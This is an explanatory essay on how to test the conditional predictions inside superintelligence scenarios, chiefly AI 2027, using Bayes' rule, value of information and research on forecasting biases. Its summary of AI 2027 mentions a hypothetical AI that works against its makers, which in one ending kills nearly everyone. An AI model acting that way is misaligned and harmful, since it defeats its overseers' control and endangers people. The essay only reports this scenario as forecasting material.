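# Forecasting superintelligence from scenarios: how to test conditional predictions about economic and political precursors

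## Superintelligence scenarios and the conditional predictions inside them

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026, and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will. A related term, transformative AI, is defined by effects rather than abilities. It means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Either could come first. A company could have a superintelligence for months before economic statistics changed, and an AI that was still worse than the best people at some tasks might transform the economy.

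Many forecasts of superintelligence consist of a date or a probability curve. A scenario forecast is a dated, connected story of how the future goes, offered as a guide to what will happen. The main example below is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until it has superintelligence in December 2027. Nobody can check that last event ahead of time, but the scenario also includes earlier predictions about revenue, jobs, protests, espionage and government action that can be checked.

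A precursor is an event that a scenario places before superintelligence. An indicator is a measurable quantity or event that people use to judge whether the precursor has occurred. For example, the number of job advertisements for junior programmers is one possible indicator for the precursor "AI disrupts the market for junior programmers". A conditional forecast has the form "if A, then B with probability p", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. A scenario forecast contains dozens of conditional forecasts, though few are written in that form.

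### Scenarios for planning and scenarios for prediction

Scenarios began as a planning tool. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described how a nuclear war might start and unfold so that officials would consider cases they preferred not to think about. Planners at the oil company Shell took up the method around 1970, giving managers several contrasting futures without claiming that any of them would happen. They wanted managers to consider a wider range of futures, and the scenarios could help with that even if none came true. A recent AI example close to this tradition is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG. In one of its scenarios, real-world uses of AI disappoint, investors lose enthusiasm, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up.

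Unlike a planning scenario, a scenario forecast is wrong if events turn out differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy, though they hope the events they depict don't happen. They also defend the exercise as useful for planning, comparing it to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. Their scenario is therefore something of a hybrid, and readers have to know which parts are meant as predictions.

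Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the high-level points (the timeline, whether the AI's goals go wrong, how far the government gets involved). The details are often guesses that fill a gap. He gave the particular goals that the AI develops in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The team also did not simply choose the most likely event at every step because, as Lifland explained, that would leave out drastic events that are unlikely in any given month but become likely over a longer period. For example, if such an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

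### How the authors built AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with his help, Thomas Larsen joined that summer, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-played war game, and comments from more than 100 people.

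Separate quantitative forecasts accompany the story, but they only partly determined it. According to Lifland, the team finished most of the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the story. The timelines forecast (when AI automates coding) and the takeoff forecast (how fast AI improves after that) came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones, but these two forecasts are mostly after-the-fact explanations of the team's reasoning.

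The date for automated coding depends on a trend in time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had found that this length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every four months from 2024 on. A copy of the scenario that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the scenario's own summary of how it used the trend. The forecast starts at 30 minutes, assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that each later doubling is 15% easier than the one before, and requires a horizon of a little over a year for automated coding.

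Readers can roughly reproduce this calculation. Going from half an hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about twelve doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and "15% easier" means that each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, the twelve take 4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / 0.15, or about 23 months. Counting from April 2025, they end in March 2027, the date in the story. If every doubling takes four months, they take 48 months and end in spring 2029. The assumption that doublings get easier therefore moves the date forward by about two years. Lifland told AXRP that the shape of this curve is very hard to determine, and that the accelerating version had only 45% of the weight in the original model.

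Many readers missed that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely single year for the arrival of AI at this level, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were later. The two differ when a distribution has a long right tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put well over half of the probability after it. *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes the story as "something like our mode". In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other members had medians running into the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. The misunderstanding persisted, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo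 founded to do this work, published a further clarification.

The scenario has two endings, which share the same story until October 2027. That month, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the second, the company slows down, switches to a design that people can monitor better, and gets a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. The team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make one seem realistic. Because the branches are identical before October 2027, no precursor up to that point can show which ending is the better forecast.

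### The milestones

The scenario includes a series of milestones between automated coding and superintelligence. The dates below are from the first ending. The last column gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of how many times faster AI research goes at each milestone than it would with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in *AI 2027* | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
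| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

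For each gap, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to cross it, then divided by the speed-up from AI. The gap from coder to researcher, for example, takes five months in the scenario. They thought humans alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, and assumed the speed-up would grow exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way. If x is the fraction of the gap already crossed, the time needed is (42/5) × ∫₀¹ 5⁻ˣ dx, or about 4.2 months. The whole rapid climb depends on the human-only time and the speed-up. If the speed-up had stayed at 5, the same gap would have taken more than eight months.

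*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced this setup with a single model in December 2025 and adjusted the definitions. The first milestone became the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The paper also set a threshold for superintelligence. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

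The same post contains explicit conditional forecasts. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder, and a 60% chance within three years. His model gave 26% and 43%, but he raised both figures, partly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

How soon superintelligence is expected to follow a superhuman coder depends on when the coder arrives. The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. In their notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that a later coder would also mean slower progress afterwards, because if automating coding takes a long time, the next stages probably will too. They are therefore more confident that superintelligence would follow within a year if the coder arrives in March 2027 than if it arrives in 2032.

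### The story as a chain of "if A, then B"

The table below restates the scenario's account of 2026 and 2027 as conditional claims. "Cause" marks a link for which the scenario gives a mechanism, and "order" marks a link where one event merely comes before another.

| Period | Capability | Economy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | If the leading company uses its own AI for research, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 (cause) | If AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026 (cause) | If that market is in turmoil, the US Defense Department starts contracting the leading company in late 2026 (order) |
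| January to March 2027 | If thousands of AI copies do research, the company has a superhuman coder by March (cause) | If AI has taken some jobs by late 2026, a superhuman coder follows by March (order) | If the AI is almost as good as the best hackers, it becomes the administration's second priority, up from fifth, and China steals it in February (cause) |
| April to August 2027 | If AI does all the coding, it can do all AI research by August (cause) | If the company releases a cheap version in July, hiring of new programmers nearly stops (cause) | If AI dominates AI research, the White House tightens chip export controls in August (cause) |
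| September to December 2027 | If AI does all AI research, superintelligence arrives by December (cause) | If AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs of 2024, and unemployment has risen by one point in a year, by October, superintelligence follows in December (order) | If an insider leaks the warning signs in October, Congress issues subpoenas and the government joins a committee overseeing the company (cause) |

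Each event in the capability column leads to the next, and most of the economy column follows from them. Job losses are a by-product, so unemployment could stay flat through 2027 without affecting the mechanism that produces superintelligence. The political events differ in how much they affect the outcome. The protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026 changes little, but the theft in February matters a good deal because it leaves China only two months behind, which gives the committee its main argument for not slowing down.

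Revenue is the economic step with the strongest case for being both a cause and an effect. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the leading company would take in $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, as customers pay for agents that can stand in for remote workers. Revenue on that scale justifies the data centres on which the company trains and runs the next model. Dean warned that these projections depend far more than his estimates of chip production on the rapid progress in capability that the scenario assumes. They should therefore be treated as predictions conditional on that progress before they are used as conditions for later predictions.

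Events in the economy column also lag behind AI capabilities, because in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself from January 2027. The public gets a cheap descendant of the superhuman coder only in July. In May, officials take comfort that the lack of a release postpones any job losses. An observer who watched only payrolls would learn of the March breakthrough at least four months late.

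Rows with later dates also deserve less weight. In the notes that Manuel reproduced, the authors called their forecast through the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the forecast departs from those trends because AI speeds up AI research, and the authors thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they predicted.

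### Two other scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a predecessor to *AI 2027*, a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that narrates AI development year by year up to 2026. He wrote it largely from intuition, and it stops short of superintelligence. People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because the earlier post had a reputation for accuracy, which Astral Codex Ten did much to spread.

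"Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, is more argument than story. Aschenbrenner measured the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency in powers of ten, extrapolated the trends, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027. He expected superintelligence to follow by the end of the decade. Before then, he expected a series of economic and political steps, including enormous computing clusters and a US government project to build the technology.

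### Steps, timing and links

We can test whether each step in such a forecast happened, whether it happened on time, and whether the link between one step and the next held.

Some steps are easy to check, such as whether China steals the weights of a leading American model, though the public might not hear of a theft. "Turmoil" in the market for junior engineers is harder to check because the scenario gives no number for it. Someone has to write resolution criteria, the rules that settle whether a forecast came true, and two reasonable people could write criteria that give opposite answers.

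A scenario's dates can be wrong even if the rest of it is right. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2029 and an AI that can do all AI research follows five months later, the dates in *AI 2027* will be two years off, but its most important claim about speed will have held. The forecast would be more seriously wrong if the coder arrived in March 2027, as predicted, but full automation of research took another six years, because the mechanism that was supposed to produce superintelligence would have failed.

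Links are the hardest of the three to test because two steps can occur in the predicted order, and on schedule, for unrelated reasons. Companies might stop hiring junior programmers because interest rates rose or because they had hired too many a few years earlier. That step would then be scored as a correct prediction, even though the claim that AI caused it would be false. A link also remains untested if its first step never occurs, however many of the scenario's other predictions come true.

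## When an early sign is informative: the probability behind conditional predictions

Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and companies then stop hiring junior programmers, as *AI 2027* predicted. How far the reader should raise that estimate depends on how likely the hiring freeze would be if superintelligence were coming by 2030, and how likely the freeze would be if superintelligence were not. *AI 2027* describes what to expect if superintelligence is on the way, which helps with the first probability, but the reader still has to estimate the second.

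### Bayes' rule and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule combines the two numbers. In odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. An indicator is diagnostic if its likelihood ratio is far from 1, since a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

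The table applies the rule to two signs with invented numbers, starting from 30% in both cases.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign if superintelligence is coming by 2030 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of the sign if it is not | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio if the sign appears | 1.5 | 10 |
| New probability if the sign appears | 39% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio if the sign is missing | 0.25 | 0.82 |
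| New probability if the sign is missing | 10% | 26% |

For the common sign, 3/7 × 0.9/0.6 gives odds of 9 to 14, or 39%. If the sign fails to appear, the ratio is 0.1/0.4 and the odds fall to 3 to 28, or 10%. The common sign's absence is therefore much stronger evidence than its appearance. The rare sign raises the forecast to 81% if it appears, but its absence lowers the starting 30% by only four points, because even a world heading for superintelligence would usually not produce it.

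The difference between common and rare signs matters when judging precursors that never happen. Growth in computing power is close to a common sign for *AI 2027*. The scenario's mechanism depends on it, so a two-year halt would count heavily against the forecast. China's theft of an American model is closer to a rare sign. It is one of the most dramatic events in the story, but superintelligence could easily arrive without it, so its absence should count only slightly against the forecast. Giving all the scenario's hits and misses equal weight ignores this difference.

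The forecaster's two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must also average to the original 30%. The forecaster expects to see the common sign with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. The updated probability is 39% if the sign appears and 10% if it doesn't, and 0.69 × 39% + 0.31 × 10% is 30%. So if seeing a sign would make someone more confident, not seeing it has to make them less confident. A commentator who treats an investment boom as proof that superintelligence is near, but would have treated a crash as a healthy pause on the way there, breaks this rule.

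### Value of information

Before either sign is due, a forecaster might want to know which is the better one to watch. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, faced this problem when they ranked possible early questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. They used value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their belief about a later one:

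value of information = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

Here c is the early sign and U is the later event. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves from p to q, it is:

KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The formula weights each possible change of mind by the chance that it will happen.

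The forecaster's initial uncertainty limits the result. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance. To be consistent, he can give himself at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%, so no question is worth much to him in absolute terms. (By the same logic, a sign with an even chance of appearing cannot lift a 30% forecast above 60%.) To compare forecasters fairly, they divide by the highest value possible, which is the entropy of U:

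percentage of maximum = value of information / H(U), where H(U) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A question that settled U outright would score 100%, and an irrelevant one would score zero. For the two invented signs, with logarithms to base 2 and so in bits, the figures are:

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 0.69 | 0.074 |
| Divergence if it appears | 0.027 | 0.806 |
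| Divergence if it is missing | 0.174 | 0.006 |
| Value of information | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| Percentage of maximum (entropy 0.881) | 8.3% | 7.4% |

The common sign scores slightly higher, although its likelihood ratio when it appears is only 1.5, compared with 10 for the rare sign. About three-quarters of the common sign's value comes from the possibility that it will not appear, while over nine-tenths of the rare sign's value comes from the 7% chance that it will. If the rare sign were ten times rarer (0.02 against 0.002), its appearance would still raise the forecast to 81%, but it would score only 0.7%. Real questions tend to score lower than these invented ones. The best question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues averaged 6.34% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

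McCaslin and colleagues interpret the percentage as the share of the uncertainty about U that learning the answer to a question removes, on average. A particular answer can still leave the forecaster less sure. If the common sign appears, for example, the forecast rises from 30% to 39%, which is closer to even odds.

The same quantity has an older name, mutual information. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, uses it to draw out what experts believe. In her example, an expert first gives U a probability of 10%, then estimates the probability of a related event and how U depends on it, and finds that these answers imply 13% for U. She keeps such inconsistencies because she considers a question informative if it changes someone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues instead asked respondents to revise answers that could not all be true. Their approach seems safer for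 ranking indicators, because any gap between the stated and implied probabilities raises a question's score, so a careless forecaster can make a question look more informative than it is.

Molly also rules out signs whose criteria overlap with those of the final question. "A leading company announces that its AI beats the best humans at nearly everything" would score very well as an indicator of superintelligence, but only because it is almost the same event. The calculation also measures what a forecaster believes, so a useless sign can get a high score if the forecaster is wrong about how it relates to superintelligence.

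### Why a long story can be improbable and its ending likely

To get the probability of a whole scenario, we multiply the probabilities of its links, each conditional on the links before it. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when each link is likely. Six links at 0.8 give 0.8⁶, or 26%, and twelve give 7%. Lifland told AXRP that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work with.

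However, 26% is only the probability of reaching the ending by that route. The ending could still come about if a step in the story fails to happen. For example, superintelligence could come from a company that nobody stole from, under a president who took no interest in it. If the ending comes about in 20% of the cases where at least one step fails, its total probability is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.2, or 41%. So the improbability of *AI 2027* as a whole is a poor reason to dismiss superintelligence in this decade.

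In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how multiplying the probabilities of successive stages goes wrong in practice. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each of them 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had not really imagined the later stages in a world where Trump had already passed the earlier ones and was therefore a much stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. Yudkowsky added that some listed stages may be avoidable, and that people tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make any outcome look impossible.

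As some readers objected, multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, but each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If AI automated coding in March 2027, exactly when *AI 2027* said it would, the scenario's account of AI progress would have passed a hard test. The later steps would then deserve higher probabilities than they did in April 2025.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that listing many alternative routes to an outcome and giving each a moderate probability can produce a very high combined probability. Six independent routes at 20% each, for example, give 74%. The 20% allowance for other routes in the calculation above therefore needs its own justification.

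A similar confusion affects the scenario's date, which was the authors' most likely year but not their median. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that by the authors' own beliefs "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". One of the authors replied that each of them gave at least about 20% to superhuman coders by 2027. If 2027 passes without superhuman coders, the likelihood ratio for a forecaster who gave them 20% is 0.8, even against a rival who was certain they wouldn't arrive by then. That is weak evidence against the forecaster, though it might still do a lot of damage to the authors' reputation.

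### How a sign can mislead

The 0.6 in the first table is an average over different futures. "No superintelligence by 2030" covers both a world where it arrives in 2033 by much the same route and a world where progress stalls. Suppose each has a 35% chance, and the common sign appears with probability 0.85 in the late world and 0.35 in the stalled one, which averages to 0.6. When the sign appears, the probability of the stalled world falls from 35% to 18%, while the late world rises from 35% to 43% and superintelligence by 2030 rises from 30% to 39%. The sign is decent evidence against a stall, but it barely helps to distinguish 2030 from 2033, because it is almost as likely in the late world (0.85) as in the world where superintelligence arrives by 2030 (0.9), a ratio of only 1.06. Rapid revenue growth at AI companies may well be a sign of this kind.

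Lags matter most when a sign is missing. The fall to 10% in the table assumes that the sign has had time to appear. At an early check, the probability that it has appeared might be 0.3 if superintelligence is coming and 0.25 if not. Its absence would then lower the forecaster's probability of superintelligence only from 30% to 29%. Payrolls lag in this way in *AI 2027*, so flat payroll figures in spring 2027 would be almost no evidence against a breakthrough in March.

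Signs with a common cause are easy to count twice. Data-centre spending and the share prices of chip makers, for instance, both rise when investors are enthusiastic about AI. A forecaster who starts at 30%, sees two rare signs and multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 10 for each will reach 98%. If the second sign was bound to follow the first whether or not superintelligence was coming, it adds no information, and the forecast should stay at the 81% justified by the first sign alone. To weigh the second sign correctly, the forecaster needs its probability given the first, both in a world with superintelligence and in a world without.

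In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three methods to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolated time horizon, one used company revenue, and one used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. A small increase seems about right, because the methods were far from independent. The same few people chose the parameters by judgement and used the same underlying model to convert them into dates. The group admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

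An indicator can also become a worse measure of what it was chosen to track. The AI Futures Project used revenue as a guide to how capable AI is, but noted that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company could raise its revenue by moving chips from research to sales, which would probably slow its progress. Security ratings have a similar problem. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain in mid-2026 as secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. When the group checked this against real companies, it was unsure how to fit AI agents into a rating scheme built around human attackers.

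An early sign is least informative when its definition is chosen after the fact. *AI 2027* predicted "turmoil" in the market for junior software engineers. Suppose there are ten reasonable, independent measures of turmoil, each with a 50% chance of showing it if the prediction is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. A single measure chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If someone may pick the measure afterwards, the chance that at least one shows turmoil is 99.9% if the prediction is right and 89% if it is wrong. The ratio falls to 1.1, and the prediction is very likely to pass the test even if it is wrong.

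The AI Futures Project faced this temptation over public attention to AI, its biggest error in the August grading. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure than the survey it had used, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It may be right, but if it switched measures because the survey contradicted its forecast, a match with the new measure could not count as a successful prediction.

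### Conditional forecasts that nobody can score

A conditional forecast is void if its condition is never met. Lifland's 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of an Automated Coder cannot be tested until an Automated Coder exists. In a chain of six links, each with a 0.8 probability of holding if the earlier ones hold, the sixth can be tested only if the first five hold, which happens 33% of the time. The links closest to superintelligence are therefore the least likely to be tested, although readers most want to check them.

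Forecasting "A and B" instead of "B if A" guarantees a score but does little to test the conditional estimate. Someone who gives A a 20% chance, and B a 90% chance if A happens, would forecast "A and B" at 18%. If A fails, "A and B" fails too, so the forecast gets a score, but that score reflects the estimate of A and leaves the 90% untested.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, handles conditional predictions more usefully by pairing a yes-or-no parent question with a child question. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once for each answer to the parent, so one of the two forecasts applies whatever happens. Scenario authors could likewise write down what they expect if a precursor doesn't arrive, which would let readers test their predictions in that case too.

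Traders also have less incentive to correct a forecast that is likely to be voided. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on an outcome, and the market refunds them if the condition is not met. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the betting site Manifold, points out that a trader with a savings account paying 4% may not bother to correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents and is really worth 80 cents if the condition holds. The expected profit is 30 cents if the condition is certain, but if it has a 5% chance, the expected profit is only 1.5 cents, less than the 2 cents the savings account would pay on the same money in one year. Prices conditional on unlikely events, such as a government takeover of the leading AI company, therefore deserve little trust.

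### "If A happens" and "if we bring about A"

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to act on it. In *AI 2027*, for example, the White House tightens chip export controls. A forecaster who hears that this has happened might reasonably raise their probability of superintelligence, since officials probably acted on alarming information. But tightening the controls doesn't necessarily bring superintelligence closer, and might even delay it.

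Statisticians write P(B|A) for the chance of B given that we observe A, and P(B|do(A)) for the chance of B if someone makes A happen. P(B|A) is the right quantity for prediction, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. Policy decisions usually depend on P(B|do(A)) instead.

Prediction-market enthusiasts have argued about this difference at length, because the economist Robin Hanson proposed that institutions make decisions with conditional markets, a system called futarchy. A company's board might run one market on its share price if the chief executive leaves and another on the price if the chief executive stays, then choose the option with the higher price. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) objects that such markets estimate P(B|A) rather than the effect of A on B. One example is a pair of markets on nuclear war, conditional on whether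 President Trump enforces a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but also whatever the decision revealed about Trump's mood and what else he might do.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Dynomight imagined a market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads, but traders should pay more for coin B, because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this market with real traders and a rule that he would reveal coin B's type a day before the close. The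 traders bid coin B up to about 90%.

Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can solve the problem as long as a low price cancels the bets. Two traders might agree about everything in the cases where the bet goes ahead but disagree about the cases where it is cancelled. They would pay the same price, so nobody could tell from the price which of them is right.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the coin prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He argued that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone uses it to make the decision. The bias goes away if the market decides at once, or if the people deciding have already traded on what they know. A board that is unsure when to act could hold a fresh market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson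 also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, to get an unbiased estimate of what happens without the change.

Dynomight and Hanson never fully settled their disagreement. When Dynomight asked whether market prices converge on the causal probability, Hanson answered that they converge on the most profitable conditional estimate, and that decisions should be based on that estimate. They mostly agree about the coin example, and the practical question is whether a real institution can keep new information from arriving after the market sets a price and before the decision is made.

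A forecast about superintelligence that is conditional on a political decision can be useful as a warning sign, but it is usually poor evidence about what the policy would do. Officials who decide on export controls or a government takeover may know about unreleased models that outside forecasters don't. This is Hanson's problematic sequence, and none of his remedies is available, since officials won't bet on what they know or tighten controls at random.

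### Conditions that protect a forecast from failure

Some conditions make a forecast harder to refute. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said it had been unclear about what it was forecasting. It had implied in its supplementary materials that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group decided to make its forecasts from then on "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", and edited the older materials to match. It thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

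There is a good case for the change, because predicting how fast engineers can improve AI takes different knowledge from predicting what Congress will do, and readers can supply the political part themselves. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. A reader who sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and thinks it would halve Halstead's figure, gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%.

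The condition makes the forecast hard to grade. Taken literally, it almost never holds, because a company that delays a training run for one safety test is already going slower than is technically feasible. People can also apply it selectively. If the Automated Coder arrives on time despite some regulation, people will count the forecast as a success, but if it arrives late, the forecast's defenders can blame the regulation. Suppose it arrives by January 2030 in 40 out of 100 possible histories, and people exclude half of the 60 misses as slowdowns. The forecast then looks right in 40 of the remaining 70 histories, or 57%, although the true rate was 40%. A badly overconfident forecast of 60% would seem almost perfectly calibrated.

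To prevent this, the forecasters could say in advance what counts as a slowdown and who will decide whether one has occurred, ideally before anyone knows when the Automated Coder arrived. They could also publish a probability for a slowdown and a second arrival forecast that assumes one happens. A late Automated Coder would then count against one of their forecasts whether or not a slowdown occurred.

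## Experiments on scenario thinking and on choosing indicators

The calculations above assume that the forecaster's probabilities are consistent. But people often break the rules of probability when they hear a story, and psychologists have measured some of these errors since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have asked forecasters which future events would change their minds about AI.

### A detailed story can seem more likely than its ending

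In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations between the two powers would happen in 1983.

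*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that professional forecasters gave a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.14%, but gave a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break 0.47%. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every future that contains both contains the break. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe, even though adding an event can never make a story more probable. Students made the same mistake when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

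Scenario forecasts contain many such reasons. In *AI 2027*, the theft of a model explains why the company won't slow down, and that refusal explains why superintelligence arrives in December. Someone who gives superintelligence by the end of 2027 a 5% chance before reading the story, and gives the whole story a 10% chance afterwards, has made the same error as the analysts in Istanbul.

Each analyst saw only one version of the question, however, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment shows that the added detail raised the estimates, but not which group was closer to the truth. The group that gave 0.14% may have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland.

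Tversky and Kahneman also found that fewer people make this mistake when a question asks for counts. In a question about a health survey, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. Readers of *AI 2027* could likewise imagine 100 futures in which superintelligence arrives by 2030 and count those in which China steals a model beforehand.

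### Imagining an outcome, and imagining several

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that people thought the victory they had imagined was more likely.

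Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness. Students who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. This could distort how readers weigh the parts of a scenario. A protest by 10,000 people in Washington is easier to picture than an AI improving a training algorithm, but the forecast depends much more on the algorithm.

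Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained one outcome became less biased towards it if they then explained a plausible alternative. *AI 2027* has two endings, but superintelligence arrives in both. Comparing the endings may help readers think about how well things will go, but it gives them no reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

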